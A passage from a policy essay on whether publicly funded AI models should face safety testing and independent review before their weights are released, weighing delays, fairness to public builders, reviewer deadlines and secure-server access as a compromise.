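Testing would delay a release by a few weeks or more, going by Brundage and colleagues' estimate for level 1. That could be painful for a doctoral student racing another lab, though the student could publish the paper first and the weights later. Testers would also have to keep some questions secret so that developers couldn't train for them, which means the public would have to take part of the result on trust.

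#### Review before an irreversible release

Only a model that showed a dangerous ability, such as guiding a beginner through making a pathogen, would need an independent review. The reviewer could allow the release, let vetted researchers use the model first, or keep the weights private.

The reviewer should also consider what people can already download. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can openly release a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. If an equally capable open model is already available, blocking a university's version would do some harm to science and add very little safety. Most of today's public models would probably never reach this review, and some that did would pass quickly because similar models are already available.

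A grant condition can't bind companies that don't receive grants, and some publicly funded labs might avoid it by leaving the riskiest work to a company partner. The safety tests and the review should therefore eventually apply to everyone by law. Until then, public builders would have stricter duties than companies with equally dangerous models, which is unfair to them but better than having nobody check.

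Critics of public AI say that public bodies are slow and that special interests can capture them, and they could say the same of this reviewer. Tan and colleagues respond with examples of public success, including GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. These examples show that governments can build remarkable things, but not that they can make decisions quickly, and Hubble was years late. To avoid delays, the reviewer would need a fixed deadline, perhaps the 90 days that the American biology policy sets for its national body, and a full staff before the first case arrives.

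The rule also has to cover what happens when the office misses its deadline. If the weights were then released automatically, an overworked office could cause an irreversible release by accident, but without any automatic step, a slow office could hold up a project indefinitely. A compromise would be to give approved researchers automatic access to the model on a secure server while the weights stay private. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American service that Tan and colleagues describe, already lets researchers study the internal workings of open-weight models remotely, and a similar service could host a model that is waiting for approval.

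Keeping the weights private would still reduce openness more than anything else in this scheme. Researchers would depend on the server's owner. A hospital couldn't run the model on its own machines to protect patients' records, and people who wanted to adapt it for a neglected language might have to wait or use something worse.
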